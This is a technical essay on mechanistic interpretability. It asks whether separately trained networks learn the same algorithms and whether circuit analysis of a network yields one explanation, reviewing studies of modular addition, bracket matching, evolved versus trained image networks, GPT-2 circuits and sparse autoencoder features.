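The hypothesis is also hard to test. Researchers have found clean algorithms in only a few networks, mostly small ones. Proponents answer that the others may run programs in a form that researchers can't read with current tools, much as someone probing the transistors of a games console would struggle to find the game. This is a fair reply to the claim that those networks contain no program. But if clean circuits support the hypothesis and messy ones don't count against it, looking inside networks can't refute it. Proponents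 also admit that they can't say precisely what a program is in a continuous space of weights, where one program can change into another by tiny steps with no obvious boundary between them. Until they can, the claim that training finds the simplest program doesn't yield a definite prediction.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. It holds that training, like evolution, tends to find fairly simple solutions with reusable parts and some tangled connections. Some proponents allow that networks may converge on a family of related programs instead of a single one. Such convergence would help investigators decide which algorithms to look for first, but other influences, including the architecture and the random initial weights, would still determine which program in the family a network learned.

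## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

One way to test whether training settles on a single program is to train many networks on the same small task and look inside them. The most studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and taking the remainder. Nanda found a network that does this by adding angles, which suggested that training finds one tidy algorithm for the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that slightly different networks compute the answer differently.

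### Adding on a circle

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network turns every number into an embedding, a list of learned values, then scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. In the networks the team studied most closely, the embeddings placed the numbers around several circles, in a different order on each.

A simple example with a modulus of 12 and a single circle shows how the algorithms work. The number *t* sits at 30*t* degrees on the circle, so for 10 + 3 the network starts with points at 300° and 90°.

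The Clock algorithm, which is what Nanda had found, adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use the identities

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*,

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.

They give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. Every term multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can perform these multiplications because it multiplies the information by weights that also depend on the input.

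The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. Both 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 equal 1 modulo 12. For 10 + 3, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, close to the centre. For 7 + 6, the midpoint lies at 195°, near the edge. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. Doubling the angle does this, since 15° becomes 30° and 195° becomes 390°, which is the same angle. A network can double an angle roughly by taking absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value.

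| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: final angle | Pizza: angle of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 0° | none | 0 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 60° | none | 0 |

In the last two rows the numbers are exactly opposite each other, so both midpoints fall on the centre and the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish 0 from 2. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by adding the scores from several circles, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

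### Telling the networks apart

If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, a single circle gives the answer *c* these scores:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint between *a* and *b*. It shrinks as *a* and *b* move towards opposite sides of the circle.

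Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer that had ordinary attention with one whose attention weights were constant, which removes the easy way to multiply. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. It should be near 100% for Pizza, which uses only the average of the embeddings. It was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's score depends heavily on *a* − *b*, as it should in Pizza. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

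With only three circles left in the embeddings, the ordinary network still got every sum right, while the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, and to 32.8% with one circle. On single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Distance irrelevance is calculated entirely from the scores, so anyone who can read the scores can distinguish these networks without looking inside them. The networks behave alike only if we count just the highest-scoring answer as their output. If we count the full list of scores, they compute different functions.

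To find out what determines whether a network learns Clock or Pizza, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. At a width of 128, networks with mostly constant attention used Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention used Clock, with a sharp change in between. When they varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed more ordinary attention to use Clock. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, whose weights are single numbers at any width. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

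These comparisons include only networks whose embeddings formed almost perfect circles. This was true of 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind those shapes for later work. Clock and Pizza are therefore the algorithms researchers can recognise, but they may not be the most common.

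### The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

In 2025 McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, to find 9 + 13 modulo 15, note that the sum, 22, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 5. The numbers below 15 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5 are 2, 7 and 12. Only 7 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers.

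Because a prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, the network uses approximate cosets, according to McCracken and colleagues. These are sets of numbers at which a wave has nearly the same value. Suppose the modulus is 11, the correct answer is 7, and the waves all peak at 7.

- A wave that completes one cycle over the 11 numbers is nearly as high at 6 and 8.
- A wave that completes two cycles is nearly as high at 1 and 2.
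- A wave that completes four cycles is nearly as high at 4 and 10.

Only 7 is in all three sets. The network can pick it out by adding the waves, without comparing the sets explicitly. Each wave alone gives 7 a score of 1 and the next-best numbers 0.84. The sum of all three gives 7 a score of 3 and the next-best number only 0.60.

They prove that a few waves are enough. For modulus 59, five waves with randomly chosen numbers of cycles give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. The number of waves needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so the same formula requires only nine for a modulus a hundred times larger.

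To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler layered networks, with one to four layers, on many moduli. The number of different waves grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding. Those networks use waves with every possible number of cycles, so a modulus of 59 gives 29 different waves, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. They could also replace hidden units with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed an extra kind of wave that depends on *a* + *b*. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use waves that pick out exact cosets.

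### One algorithm or two

So far the disagreement is mostly about the level of description. Clock and Pizza describe how a network combines two numbers on one circle, while the Chinese remainder account describes how it combines the results from several circles. A network can therefore run Pizza on each circle and still fit the Chinese remainder account. McCracken and colleagues make a similar point with a standard method for searching a network of links, which one programmer might implement with a queue and another with a linked list. Their account still rules out some programs, such as a lookup table.

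A follow-up by some of the same researchers disputes how the published networks themselves work. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the hidden units just after attention. If the first network ran Clock, those inputs should form a circle, with all the sums that share an answer at the same point. In both networks, the inputs instead filled a disc, as Pizza's midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The hidden units of the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which researchers had taken to be a sign of Pizza.

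They support this with a theorem. If each hidden unit responds to *a* and *b* in simple waves, and the positions of the waves follow the same distribution for both numbers, the inputs almost certainly form either a disc or a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface on which *a* and *b* have separate positions. The circle that Clock requires can't occur under these conditions. They report that the conditions nearly always hold in trained networks, and conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

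This is strong evidence that "Clock" is the wrong name for the published network. It doesn't show that ordinary and constant attention lead to the same computation, because a shared disc at one point in the network does not by itself explain the large differences in gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a torus in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. They put the disc and the torus in one class because the torus can be flattened into the disc. But a network with a torus still has *a* and *b* separately at a stage where the others have only their sum, so someone interested in that stage could reasonably count two algorithms.

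This dispute helps the pessimist's case only in part. It supports the second premise, that a function does not fix the program, at least at a fine level of detail. But researchers argued against the Clock explanation by making a new recording from publicly available weights, so evidence could bear on the question.

### Transformers that match brackets

Researchers mostly have to infer the range of possible solutions to modular addition from the networks they happen to train. For balanced brackets, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that every perfect solution of a certain kind must meet. In a balanced string such as `[()]`, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket still unmatched, so `([)]` is not balanced.

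The textbook method for matching brackets uses a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears, so the top bracket always determines which closing bracket may come next. Earlier researchers had found transformers whose attention seemed to work like this, with most of the weight on the last unmatched opening bracket.

Attention adds up a contribution from every symbol so far. Suppose a matched pair, such as `()`, left a small remainder in this total. Inserting the pair a thousand times wouldn't change which closing bracket should come next, but a thousand remainders would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that matters. A transformer that is right for strings of any length must therefore make the contributions of matched brackets cancel, which Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. They prove that the condition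 is necessary for two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth, and that a suitably built network that meets it is always right.

The condition allows many attention patterns, including one that gives every symbol the same weight. With equal weights, after `[()`, the contributions of `(` and `)` cancel and that of `[` remains, so the next layer can identify `]` as a bracket that would fit. Stack-like attention would reach the same answer by putting nearly all the weight on `[`. Wen and colleagues prove that uniform attention can handle strings of any length, and in practice networks restricted to it were more than 99% accurate.

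Wen and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training favours the stack. Their strings had fewer than 28 symbols and used two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. The networks had two layers with one set of attention weights each, and all predicted the final closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack, and they changed with the random starting weights. To measure this variation, the researchers trained each design from 40 random starts and calculated the average squared difference between attention patterns on one string of 16 brackets.

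| Attention patterns compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Purely random patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained, without information about position | 2.27 |
| Trained, with information about position | 2.20 |
| Trained, with the first layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |

Training made the patterns only a little more alike than expected by chance, except in the restricted design, where they were very similar. Wen and colleagues suggest that the restriction acts as a strong inductive bias. The amount of variety therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

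These networks behaved differently from one another on longer strings. Given 400 to 500 symbols, they did much worse than on the lengths used in training. Among networks with the restricted first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse, and adding a penalty for imbalance during training improved their accuracy. Some of the internal differences may therefore be between networks that compute different functions but happen to agree on short strings.

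The uniform solution is also closer to a stack than its attention pattern suggests. After the matched brackets cancel, the total contains only the unmatched brackets, each marked with its depth, which is the same list a stack would hold. An investigator who looked only at the attention weights would miss this, because the weights don't show what each symbol contributes or how later layers use the total.

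Looking at a single weight matrix can mislead too. Wen and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with random weights can very probably be made to approximate any given smaller transformer by setting some of its weights to zero. So two networks pruned this way can do different things and still share any one chosen matrix. The result only shows that such networks can exist, and a matrix from a trained network may be more informative. Wen and colleagues criticize "myopic" methods, which examine one component in isolation, and say this criticism doesn't contradict work that traces a whole circuit.

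### Two networks that draw the same skull

The bracket networks could differ on long strings, but a network that draws a single picture has no such unseen inputs, because the picture shows its output for every pixel. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Each hidden unit's values across the pixels can also be drawn as a picture, so we can see how the network builds up its output.

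One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the software produced the next generation by altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections. Over many generations, and without anyone setting a target, this led to a picture of a skull, whose ancestors had become symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

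The networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetrical, and the hidden units show irregular patches that don't look much like a skull.

They also changed one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. They chose which sweeps to print, but they say the selection is broadly representative, and they have published all the sweeps.

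Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms produce the two sides of the skull when one would be enough, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, including in large language models, and that these representations make it harder for a model to generalise and learn new things.

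The sweeps show how the function changes when the weights change slightly, which the original outputs can't show. This could matter for further training, as internal differences seemed to in Yang and Park's experiment. But training adjusts all the weights together, so sweeps of single weights don't show how quickly either network would learn to draw a new face.

Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganised. This is evidence against the possibility that the network has a tidy representation spread across many units, which wouldn't show in any single one.

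The cause of the difference is less clear. The evolved network grew from a small one, went through a different series of pictures, and was selected by people who probably like symmetry. Any of these could have helped. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, in which the same kind of evolution produced much more bloated networks than the originals when given Picbreeder pictures as targets. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than gradient descent.

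Generalising to language models is harder still. The main comparison uses a picture of one skull, with two other pictures as support, and the trained network had no other skulls from which to learn that skulls are usually symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but leave that experiment to others.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly about outputs. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They see this as clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for different objects. But a model with only one way of adding could make the same mistake if it failed to pass on the right numbers when the objects were animals. GPT-4 gets both sums right, and they fairly reply that it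 may still be fractured inside. Their own account of the skulls implies that correct outputs can't settle the question, and the error with the animals shows that this is also true of wrong outputs.

### Evidence that models converge

Studies of how language models add have found both separate rules for different cases and one mechanism reused across tasks. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, some of which applied only to a certain range of numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, such as which month comes six months after August.

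Both findings could be right, since a mechanism that serves many tasks might consist of many narrow rules. But the reuse in Llama is direct evidence that a language model need not have a separate way of adding for each subject. It is also another example of different programs for one task. Adding months is addition modulo 12. A small network trained only on that would probably use circles that fit the modulus, whereas Llama uses a mechanism that works in tens.

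Reuse within one model doesn't show that separately trained models resemble one another, though there is good evidence that small networks often do. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity in modular addition and lists seven studies that found it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only about a third of Zhong's one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. The discrepancy may be partly because Zhong defined a circle strictly, and partly because a list of studies that found circles doesn't show how many training runs failed to produce them.

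*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares language models more directly. It uses adapters, which translate the internal states of different models into a common format, and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each translated state as a combination of 32 features from a dictionary of 32,768. One feature responds to cardinal numbers in every model shown, and another to words for nationalities.

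When two models processed the same text, the overlap between their active features was between 0.591 and 0.614. Overlap here is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, so 0.6 means that the models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. Two sets of 32 picked at random from the whole dictionary would almost never share a feature, though some features are probably active so often that this baseline is too low. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary.

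This is good evidence that the models' states contain much of the same information, once translated. Some of the agreement may come from the adapters, which are meant to make the states comparable. The measure also can't detect how a model computes a feature or uses it. For example, a dictionary could list the same parity feature for both the running exclusive-or and the count.

The replacement test that McCracken and colleagues used on small networks is more demanding, because it alters the network and checks that the answers are still right. But it shows only that waves are enough to produce the right answers, and networks that pass could still combine their waves differently. To find out whether two models use a shared feature in the same way, an investigator would have to change that feature in each model and compare the effects on the outputs.

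## Whether circuit analysis yields a single explanation

The pessimist's third premise is that several explanations of a single network can pass researchers' tests, even when all its weights are known. Researchers have confirmed this by exhaustive search in tiny networks and by repeated search in language models. It is less clear how many of the explanations they found contradict one another.

### Two strategies for explaining a network

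Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that gives the network's answers on its own, then work out what each neuron in it computes. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for places that could hold its variables.

A circuit passes if its outputs match the full network's. Its interpretation must also be consistent, meaning that the values assigned to the neurons in one layer determine those assigned in the next. The counting network for exclusive-or shows how an interpretation can fail. Its first unit adds the two bits, so it holds 0, 1 or 2, and its second unit is above 0 only when both bits are 1. To read the first unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it "at least one bit is 1". The output is then "the first gate is true and the second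 is false", which is consistent. A cut-off between 1 and 2 makes the first unit "both bits are 1". Both gates are then false on 00 and on 01, but the network outputs 0 for 00 and 1 for 01, so no gate that takes these two as inputs could produce the output.

Researchers test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions. They first choose an alignment map, a rule that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. They then run the network and the algorithm on a base input, but replace one of the algorithm's variables and the corresponding state in the network with the values these take on a donor input. The score is the share of donor–base pairs on which the two outputs agree.

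### Counting the explanations of exclusive-or

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Each of its 18 connections can be kept or removed, which gives at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

The researchers ran every circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave every answer correctly. They then searched each of these 85 layer by layer for every cut-off and logic gate that was consistent with the layer before. To avoid inflating the count, they ignored interpretations that only swapped the labels 0 and 1, and never spread one gate over several neurons. They still found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

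For the other strategy, they picked two algorithms that build exclusive-or out of simpler gates and tried every set of neurons as a location for those gates. After discarding maps that a broader one already covered, they found 159 alignment maps with perfect scores, and each algorithm had several. The tests therefore did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

These totals overstate the disagreement. For another exclusive-or network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and these use only six different sets of cut-offs. Interpretations with the same cut-offs give every neuron the same value on every input and differ only in the names of the gates. For example, the output neuron is "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in another, where P and Q are the two neurons before it. These gates give different outputs only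 when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs.

The cut-offs conflict less than they seem to. In three of the six sets, one first-layer neuron computes "not both bits are 1", and in the other three it computes "neither bit is 1". Both are possible because the neuron's activation has separate levels for zero, one and two 1s.

| Input | Number of ones | "Not both" | "Neither" |
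|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings of this neuron are true, but each omits a distinction that the other includes. The description "it tracks the number of ones" covers both.

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignment maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such map, and none had exactly one interpretation. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because the search for these comparisons covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's parts.

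Training a network on more tasks has the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks to compute up to six gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but beyond four the change was not statistically significant. They had expected a decrease because a network with more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently and have fewer to spare.

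A network with two binary inputs is easy to match, because a circuit only has to get four outputs right. Several explanations passed even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate, so passing these tests is little evidence of what a network has learned. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. But the layers they enumerated were again only three neurons wide, so this is a weak test of how the problem scales. They accept that the problem may not affect language models, but think anyone who believes this should show why it would disappear.

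### Different circuits for one behaviour in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for one that differs from those they have already found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used a standard task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Their search penalised connections that an earlier circuit had used, and they ran each circuit with all connections outside it set to zero.

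Two circuits found in the model always gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one. One had 1,158 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and the other had 1,289. They shared 96, which is 4.1% of the connections that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

Chen and colleagues describe such circuits as alternative mechanisms that each support the task, but their results cast doubt on this. When they removed the smaller circuit from the model, the remainder chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the other circuit. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or some of the remaining connections outside that circuit interfere with it.

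The circuits in their larger experiment also seem to share a part. They searched 20 times and found 11 connections that appeared in all 20 circuits, an overlap they call negligible. But 20 random sets of connections the size of these circuits would almost certainly have none in common. With only the 11 shared connections, the model gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them form a path from the input through one late attention head to the output, and with these three alone the model scored 86.7%.

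Removing any one of the three connections from the full model barely reduced accuracy, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from their search, they could not find a circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. They did find good circuits without these connections when they treated sentences like "Mary and John ... John gave" separately from sentences like "John and Mary ... John gave". The model can therefore handle either sentence pattern without the three connections, but the researchers found no single good replacement that works for both.

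Some of this variety arises because the researchers test a circuit on so little of the model's output. GPT-2 gives a probability for every possible next token, and preferring "Mary" to "John" is a small part of that. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another method, once requiring a circuit only to get the name right and once requiring it to match all the model's probabilities. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections under the first requirement and 34.0% under the second.

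### Many circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draws a different conclusion from circuits that also vary widely. Its experiments tested whether language models process rare and common words differently. The models read a sequence of random words that began to repeat, and had to supply the next word. The words came from one of four bands, grouped by frequency in the training text, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five models gave 75 circuits.

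In the largest model, circuits from repeated searches in the same band overlapped by only 38.5%, and circuits for different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average. Searching again therefore changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the words did, so the low overlap between bands may not reflect different mechanisms.

The researchers then tested whether the connections found for only one band were useful mainly for that band. They added these connections to the core that all the conditions shared and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where they had found the connections. In all but the smallest model, the connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

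To check that their circuit tests could detect more than one mechanism, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Disabling parts of these networks confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same circuit tests detected the difference.

They also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the donor at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the swap replaced everything the model held at the last position in some layer, much like replacing the whole stored state in the parity programs. It shows that the later layers treat the result the same way across bands, but the earlier layers may still produce it in different ways. The study also didn't examine single positions or features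 inside a component, so two mechanisms could use the same components but differ within them.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that the opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored circuits by faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does and 0 if it does no better than no circuit.

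| Circuit found using | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. The addition circuit alone supplied 15% of its connections, the boxes circuit alone supplied 55%, and 28% were in both. Someone who saw only its high scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

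Rai and colleagues then compared variants of a single task, such as questions about the first or the eighth box in a list. They tested 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.93 on questions about the first object to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

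These failures suggest but don't prove that the variants use different mechanisms, because each circuit kept only the top 5% of the model's connections, and a single large mechanism might need different connections for different variants. The results also fit those of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* better than the titles suggest. Both studies used the task of continuing a repeated sequence, and on that task circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants. Testing circuits on one another's data can therefore provide evidence that mechanisms are shared or that they differ, whereas comparing lists of connections provides little evidence either way.

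### How much the search method matters

A researcher usually finds a circuit by scoring every connection on many inputs, averaging the scores and keeping the connections above some threshold. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the result is an estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty. In GPT-2, a connection's score varies a great deal from one input to another, even when calculated exactly, and faster approximate methods add further error. Small differences in the average can then change which connections are kept. If the threshold is 0.050, for example, a connection that averages 0.051 on one sample of sentences and 0.049 on another will appear only in the first circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

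Even arbitrary choices affect which circuit is found. One common method removes connections one at a time. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which the method visited the attention heads within each layer, which does not affect what the model computes. The resulting circuits had about 353 connections on average, and only 174 connections were common to all of them.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a task's circuit stays the same across examples (consistency) and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks (specificity). They studied six tasks in five models. For each example, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of the model's units, and they defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples. The units were either single neurons or whole components, which are attention heads and MLP blocks (the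 parts of a transformer that process each position separately).

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage to a task from removing its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of large components are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, because addition and school science questions mostly use the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons are specific to a task, but few neurons recur from one example to the next.

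These figures come from one scoring method. A second method gave the same contrast between components and neurons but chose different circuits. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A component circuit may therefore depend more on the method used to find it than on the task.

### Features from different random starts

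Whole components may be too coarse a unit for circuit analysis, and single neurons too fine. Many researchers instead use the features that sparse autoencoders find, which people can often recognise. But a sparse autoencoder is a small network that starts from random weights, so it could find different features each time it is trained.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations learn the same features. They trained several on activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had only about 30% of their features in common, though the overlap depended on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

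Two sets of features can differ without either being wrong. One autoencoder might have a single feature for days of the week, while another might have a feature for each day. Both could describe the activations well, and the single feature would be active whenever any of the seven was. A low share of matching features doesn't show how many of the differences are of this kind.

Features don't remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity either. Li and Subramani built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. These circuits were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one model.

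### When explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Under this definition, two incompatible explanations can both be true.

Sometimes a network has several parts that can do the same work. In GPT-2, researchers have found attention heads that contribute little to the task with Mary and John until someone disables the main ones. So two different circuits can each be enough for the task. Saying that one is enough contradicts this only if we add that nothing else would be.

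Sometimes the explanations describe the same computation in different terms. In the smaller example from Méloux and colleagues, four algorithms had perfect scores. One returns 1 when "at least one bit is 1" and "not both bits are 1" are both true. Another returns 1 when "neither bit is 1" and "both bits are 1" are both false. These two use the same neurons, and each gate in one is the negation of a gate in the other, so they are one algorithm in two notations. The other two are longer because they check twice whether at least one bit is 1, and they are also one algorithm in two notations.

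Two explanations really conflict when they predict different outputs for some change to the network's internal states. An investigator who has the weights can make that change and see which is right. In the same example, the two alignment maps for the shorter algorithm conflict in this way. Both place "not both" in the second neuron of the first layer, but one places "at least one" in the first neuron and the other places it in the third. Both maps have perfect scores.

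Suppose the input is 00 and someone replaces the third neuron's activation with the one it has on 01. If only the first two neurons mattered, the answer would stay 0, because neither has changed. But the map that uses the third neuron can have a perfect score only if the answer becomes 1. Swapping the first and third neurons in this argument gives the same objection to the other map. Each map is therefore right about the effect of changing the neurons it names, but wrong if it implies that the remaining neuron doesn't matter.

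The different circuits and alignment maps in these experiments are therefore not the lasting contradictions that the pessimist's argument requires. Many are redundant or equivalent. This last pair conflicts only if both maps are taken to be complete, and then a swap shows that both are wrong.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues attribute this partly to a psychological preference for one coherent account over several. They also describe several possible responses to their results.

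Pragmatists think an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about a method for finding alignment maps. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that the method's interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations it finds still let people predict and control what the model does.

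On exclusive-or, this standard accepts almost any explanation. All 45,543 interpretations predict the network's four answers, but so does a four-row table of inputs and outputs, which explains nothing about how the network works inside. For control, either of the two alignment maps shows how to make the network output 1 for the input 00. But an engineer simplifying the network might delete the third neuron because of the first map, and neither map shows that this is safe. Pragmatists therefore need to specify what they want to predict and control. If that includes the effects of removing or changing any part of the network, their standard becomes almost as strict as the realists'.

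Realists want to know the mechanism itself, whether or not the knowledge is useful. For the small network, they can learn much of it. Each of the three neurons in the first layer takes at most four different activations across the four inputs, so there are at most 4³ = 64 combinations. A researcher could run them all and record the outputs in a table. Only one such table is possible, and it would settle any disagreement about swaps in that layer.

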